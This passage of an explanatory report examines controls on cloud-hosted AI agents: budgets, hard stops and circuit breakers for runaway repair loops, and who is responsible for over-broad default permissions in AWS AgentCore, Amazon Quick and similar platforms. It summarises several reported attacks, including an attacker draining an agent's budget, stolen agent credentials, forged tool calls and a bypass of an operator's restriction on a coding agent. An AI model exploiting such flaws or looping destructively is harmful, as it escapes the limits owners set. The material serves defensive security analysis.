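Separate budgets keep one program from using up another's money. Forcepoint recommends setting them for each key, user and team. The shop could also give each incident its own budget, so that a loop in one repair would leave money for the next. It should at least have separate budgets for the agents that strangers can use and those that staff depend on. An attacker could still stop the public agent by using up its budget, but the repair agent would keep working.

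The owner can also stop less important work first. Microsoft's *Manage costs with budgets* gives the example of a company with a monthly budget of $1,000. When spending reaches 80% of the budget, automation stops the machines in a group marked as optional, and at 100% it stops all the company's machines. The first stage protects the main service only if the company has sorted its machines beforehand, and both stages still depend on late billing data.

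The owner can define a safe stopping state for an agent that is in the middle of a repair. At a first limit, the harness would refuse new changes but let the agent finish or undo the current one, shut down machines it no longer needs and write a note for the engineer. Only a second limit would stop it completely. The money reserved for these closing steps has to grow with the length of the agent's history. At the example prices, five closing turns cost about 63 cents after the tenth turn and $2.23 after the fiftieth. An ordinary program that undoes the change would be cheaper and more predictable because it doesn't need the model.

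Podala Narasimha's circuit breaker relies on signs other than spending, such as repeated failed repairs, repeated policy denials, and a change that doesn't improve the signal that set off the alert. A restart uses almost no tokens, so the breaker can catch a harmful loop of restarts long before a budget would. It may also stop a sound repair whose benefit takes several steps to appear.

Whichever combination the owner chooses, people and programs with less authority should be able to tighten a limit but not loosen it. Zhang and colleagues propose that the provider set the maximum, the company divide its budget among applications, and users set lower limits for their own tasks. The harness would then apply the tightest limit.

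### Evidence that would decide between them

The choice depends partly on how many of the runs that reach a limit have actually gone wrong. Let *q* be that share, *L* the extra money a runaway would spend before a person stopped it, and *H* the harm from interrupting a legitimate run. On average, a hard stop does better than an alarm when:

*q* × *L* > (1 − *q*) × *H*

With the AWS alarm that an engineer reads at nine, *L* is $1,900. If interrupting a repair would leave checkout down overnight and cost $10,000, the hard stop is better only if more than 84% of the runs that reach the limit are runaways. If the agent is writing a report and a delay would cost $500, that threshold falls to 21%. A shop could therefore reasonably use a hard stop for one agent and an alarm for another. A faster alarm lowers *L*, which favors letting the work continue, but a hard stop becomes more attractive if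 the agent can stop in a safe state, because that lowers *H*.

Khan's catalogue can't supply *q*, because it leaves out the expensive runs that turned out to be worthwhile. Companies could estimate *q* from their own records by checking what happened in every run that reached a limit. They would need to treat attacks separately, since an attacker who knows about a hard stop may trigger it on purpose.

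Researchers could measure the other two quantities by giving agents the same cloud repairs under an alarm, a fixed stop and a budget that grows with verified progress. Some runs should include a broken tool that causes a loop, and others an attacker who tries to exhaust the budget. They would record the money spent, the minutes of lost service and the system's condition after each stop. To test the alarm, they would also need the response times of real on-call staff, including at night. The test by Zhang and colleagues comes closest so far, but it used small tasks with no live service to damage, and its comparison of the two budgets included no attacker.

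## Who is responsible for unsafe default permissions?

An owner who sets limits for an agent often starts from the default permissions that the cloud platform's setup tool created. Cloud providers and security researchers disagree about who is responsible for preventing abuse when those defaults are too broad.

Cloud providers divide security work with their customers under the shared responsibility model. The provider secures the platform's machines and software, and the customer decides who may use the resources in its account. A default role doesn't fit clearly on either side of this division, because the provider's tool creates it but the customer owns it.

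### The providers' case

AWS told Unit 42 that the roles its AgentCore starter toolkit created "should never be used in a production system". On this view, the toolkit helps developers try the platform quickly, and they should write a narrower role before using the agent in production. AWS's documentation now describes the automatic roles as meant for development and testing.

The customer also knows things AWS doesn't, such as which of its staff may see sales records. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* (2026) describes a design AWS published for a company whose sales and finance staff share one agent. Each employee's login token records their department, which the services holding the data use to decide what the agent may retrieve. AWS supplies the parts, but the company has to record the departments and set the rules in each service. For shared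 document collections, AWS warns that its filter works only at the application level and recommends separate collections where a company needs stricter isolation.

AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, wrote on 23 November 2026 that an agent working for an employee should have no more permissions than that employee, and that many jobs require fewer. Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026) concludes that buyers must decide what the software may do before giving it work. At AWS's re:Invent conference soon afterwards, Garman presented IAM for Agents, which gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that he sees it as AWS's responsibility to help companies "understand and control" the risks and costs of agents. This commits AWS to providing better tools, which customers would still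 have to use.

### What the setup tool already knew

The argument that customers know their own business best doesn't explain most of what Unit 42 found. The starter toolkit created each agent's resources, so it could presumably have listed those in the role instead of using wildcards. Preventing the public agent from accessing the refund agent's conversations doesn't require understanding the shop's business. The role also fits poorly with Garman's rule, since few employees need to read every agent's memory and download every container image in the account. AWS later narrowed AgentCore's default role, which suggests that tighter defaults were practical.

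The argument from the documentation does not apply to customers who deployed agents before AWS added its warning. AWS added the warning only after Unit 42 reported the roles on 17 November 2025. In the description that Unit 42 quotes, AWS also presents the toolkit as a way to deploy agents to AgentCore, without limiting it to tests.

Customers remain responsible for permissions that depend on their own work. If the shop attaches a role that can read every sales record to its public agent, AWS can hardly know that this is a mistake. But AWS chose a wildcard that covers other agents' resources, and it was better placed than its customers to notice this.

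### Customers who followed the instructions

Shared responsibility also depends on the customer's settings working. Help Net Security's *Amazon Quick authorization bypass let users reach blocked AI chat agents* (2026) describes a case in which those settings failed. Amazon Quick, a business analysis service, creates a chat agent as soon as a company turns the service on. Jason Kao, the founder of Fog Security, used Quick's settings to deny all chat-agent features across an account. He then signed in as an ordinary user and sent a question directly to the service behind the interface, and the agent answered.

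AWS had enforced the restriction only in the interface. Administrators could not add a second safeguard, because AWS's general access policies don't control these features. The flaw did not let anyone reach another company's account.

Kao reported the flaw on 4 March 2026, and AWS had fixed it in every production region by 12 March. AWS rated the severity "none" and did not notify customers. Kao argues that AWS should have notified them, because administrators could not reliably enforce a restriction they had set. A company that had told an auditor that nobody could use the chat agent would have been wrong without knowing it.

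In a similar case, Google's coding agent failed to enforce an operator's restriction in tests by Novee's Elad Meged. According to Help Net Security, Meged was using the settings that Google's documentation recommends for pipelines that process untrusted input, so an owner who followed the documentation would have been exposed.

Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Observer that customers should think about independent assurance when one provider supplies the infrastructure, the agent platform and the security controls. Kao's test of whether a "deny" setting worked was a simple example of such assurance.

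### A warning, a new default or a repair

A provider that learns of an unsafe default can warn customers, change the default permissions for new agents, or repair the agents that are already running. AWS's responses to Unit 42 and Zenity differed in which of these steps they included.

The day after Unit 42's report, AWS said it was investigating. It asked for more details on 14 December and sent clarifications on 28 January 2026. As a result, AWS added the warning to the documentation but did not change the roles.

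Zenity reported its attack in December 2025. AWS made the credentials harder to steal by February 2026, when it had moved AgentCore to the stricter version of the metadata service, but it took until September, about nine months after the report, to remove the excessive permissions that increased what a thief could do with them, according to SC Media, which relies on reporting by The Register. Unit 42 had told AWS about many of the same permissions before Zenity did.

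Neither change necessarily applied to every existing agent. Trend Micro's *Require MMDSv2 for AgentCore Runtime* advises customers to check that each runtime requires the stricter metadata service, which suggests that the requirement is set separately for each agent. Narrowing the default role for new agents doesn't by itself narrow customers' existing roles, and SC Media's account doesn't establish whether AWS changed those too.

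In another case, AWS made a full repair without customers having to do anything. By the end of July 2026, it had blocked the forged tool calls in AgentCore's harness on its own servers, according to The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026). Google and Vercel fixed the related flaws in new versions of software that customers run themselves, so an agent remained exposed until its owner upgraded.

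| Problem | Provider's response | What an existing agent needed |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCore toolkit's broad roles | Warning in the documentation | A new role written by the owner |
| AgentCore's older metadata service | Stricter version for the platform | Possibly a change of setting |
| AgentCore's default role | Narrower permissions | Possibly a new role |
| Vertex AI's broad default permissions | Clearer documentation | The owner's own review |
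| Amazon Quick's missing check | Repair in every region | Nothing |
| Forged tool calls in AgentCore's harness | Repair on AWS's servers | Nothing |
| Forged tool calls in Google's and Vercel's kits | New versions | An upgrade |
| Command injection in AgentCore's Python kit | New versions | An upgrade |

Google's clearer documentation for Vertex AI is effectively a warning, because it helps only customers who read it and act on it. AWS first responded similarly to the name-lookup leak in AgentCore's sandbox, by changing the sandbox's description, and closed the leak months later.

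The choice of response affects how many agents stay exposed. Suppose 1,000 agents run on a broad default role and customers deploy 100 more each month. If a share *w* of owners follows a warning, the number still exposed after *m* months is:

(1 − *w*) × (1,000 + 100*m*)

| Response | Exposed agents after six months |
|---|---|
| A warning that 30% of owners follow | 1,120 |
| A narrower default for new agents | 1,000 |
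| Both | 700 |
| A narrower default and a repair of existing roles | 0 |

With these invented numbers, more agents are exposed six months after the warning than on the day AWS published it. At least 37.5% of owners would have to follow the warning to keep the number of exposed agents from growing. Exposure will grow in any fast-growing service if few owners act.

### The risk in repairing a customer's role

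Providers have good reason to hesitate before changing a role that a customer is using. Suppose the shop's refund agent calls the public agent to check whether a parcel has arrived. If AWS removed the permission to invoke other agents overnight, refunds would stop, and the shop might not know why. By contrast, AWS could fix Amazon Quick promptly because few honest users could have depended on bypassing a setting meant to block them.

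Who can fix an unsafe default also depends on who owns the policy. When AWS updates one of its ready-made policies, the new version applies to every role that uses it. The toolkit instead generated a policy in each customer's account, so AWS would have had to edit policies its customers owned. Automatic updates can also make permissions less safe, as when AWS widened its ready-made policy for the DevOps Agent in August 2026.

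A provider could avoid these problems by sending each affected owner a list of the roles that still have the broad permissions, with a narrower replacement the owner could test before switching. This would reach owners who never return to the documentation after their first deployment. It wouldn't help those who ignore the message, so the provider might also set a date after which it stops accepting the old role for public agents.

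### Bugs and permissions get different treatment

AWS treated a programming error in the starter toolkit very differently from the toolkit's roles. The toolkit failed to check who owned a storage location it used when building an agent, so an outsider might have been able to add code that would run in AgentCore. AWS (2026) published a security bulletin about the error on 16 March, listing the affected versions and telling customers to upgrade to version 0.1.13.

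SecureW2 notes that the broad roles have no entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. Many companies use scanners that compare their installed programs with that catalogue. These scanners can report an outdated toolkit, but not a role that works as AWS designed it. Companies therefore have to check for broad permissions separately, even though these may expose more than the programming error did.

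Upgrading may not fully fix an unsafe default. AWS's *CVE-2026-87912 and CVE-2026-87913* (2026) concerns two tools that send a customer's source code to AWS for security checks. The tools put the code in storage whose name an outsider could predict and register first, which might have given the outsider the code and any credentials in it. AWS fixed the tools in September 2026 but warned that upgrading doesn't take back a name someone else has already registered, so customers have to check that the storage belongs to them.

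Fixing flaws one at a time can also leave the underlying design in place. Meged thinks Anthropic was right to pay his bounties, but he told Help Net Security that paying for each bypass suggests a problem is fixed when the exposure remains. He prefers Google's title for its fix, "Update to the Trust Model", because he sees it as an admission that the design was at fault.

### Guidance for companies that use agents

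Gee Rittenhouse, who runs several AWS security services, wrote recent guidance with three AWS specialists and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They recommend "default-deny" for tool calls, meaning that software refuses any call that no rule allows, and consider it the most critical design pattern for securing agents, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* (2026).

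Their advice is about tool calls, not cloud roles, but the same reasoning counts against wildcard roles, which allow access to resources that nobody has considered. They also recommend collecting at least 30 days of data on an agent's normal behaviour before tuning the rules that detect unusual activity. Monitoring is therefore least reliable during the agent's first month, which makes it a poor substitute for a safe default.

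Official guidance does less to settle who is responsible for a default. Observer reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to name the people responsible for their agents and keep records of what the agents do. This helps a company find out who approved a role, but it doesn't establish which permissions the provider's tool should have included in that role by default. NIST's unfinished guide to agent identity could address this.

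### How many owners keep the default

The dispute depends largely on what share of working agents still use the role their setup tool created. AWS's warning is a reasonable response if nearly all owners replace that role before giving the agent real work. But if most keep it, AWS in practice decides their agents' permissions, whatever its documentation advises.

A McKinsey survey found that 80% of organisations had adopted AI but only 10% had governance for it, according to Help Net Security. In a SANS survey cited by ITPro, 76% of organisations reported sharp growth in identities that belong to programs rather than people. Companies with many new identities and little oversight probably leave some default roles in place, but neither survey counted these roles.

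AWS is in the best position to count the agents on default roles, because it stores the roles and checks every request made under them. It could publish the share of agents still on these roles 30, 90 and 180 days after deployment, with separate figures for test agents and those that serve customers. Comparing these figures from before and after the warning would show how many owners followed it. AWS could also report how many of the broad permissions these agents had used. If they had used almost none, AWS could narrow existing roles with little risk of breaking anything.

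A trial could test whether broad defaults make a platform easier to start using. A provider would give half of its new customers a role limited to the resources the tool had just created, and the other half the broad role. It would compare how long each group took to get an agent working, how many gave up, and how many in the first group later widened the role. If the first group did about as well, the provider would have little reason to offer the broad role, even for tests.
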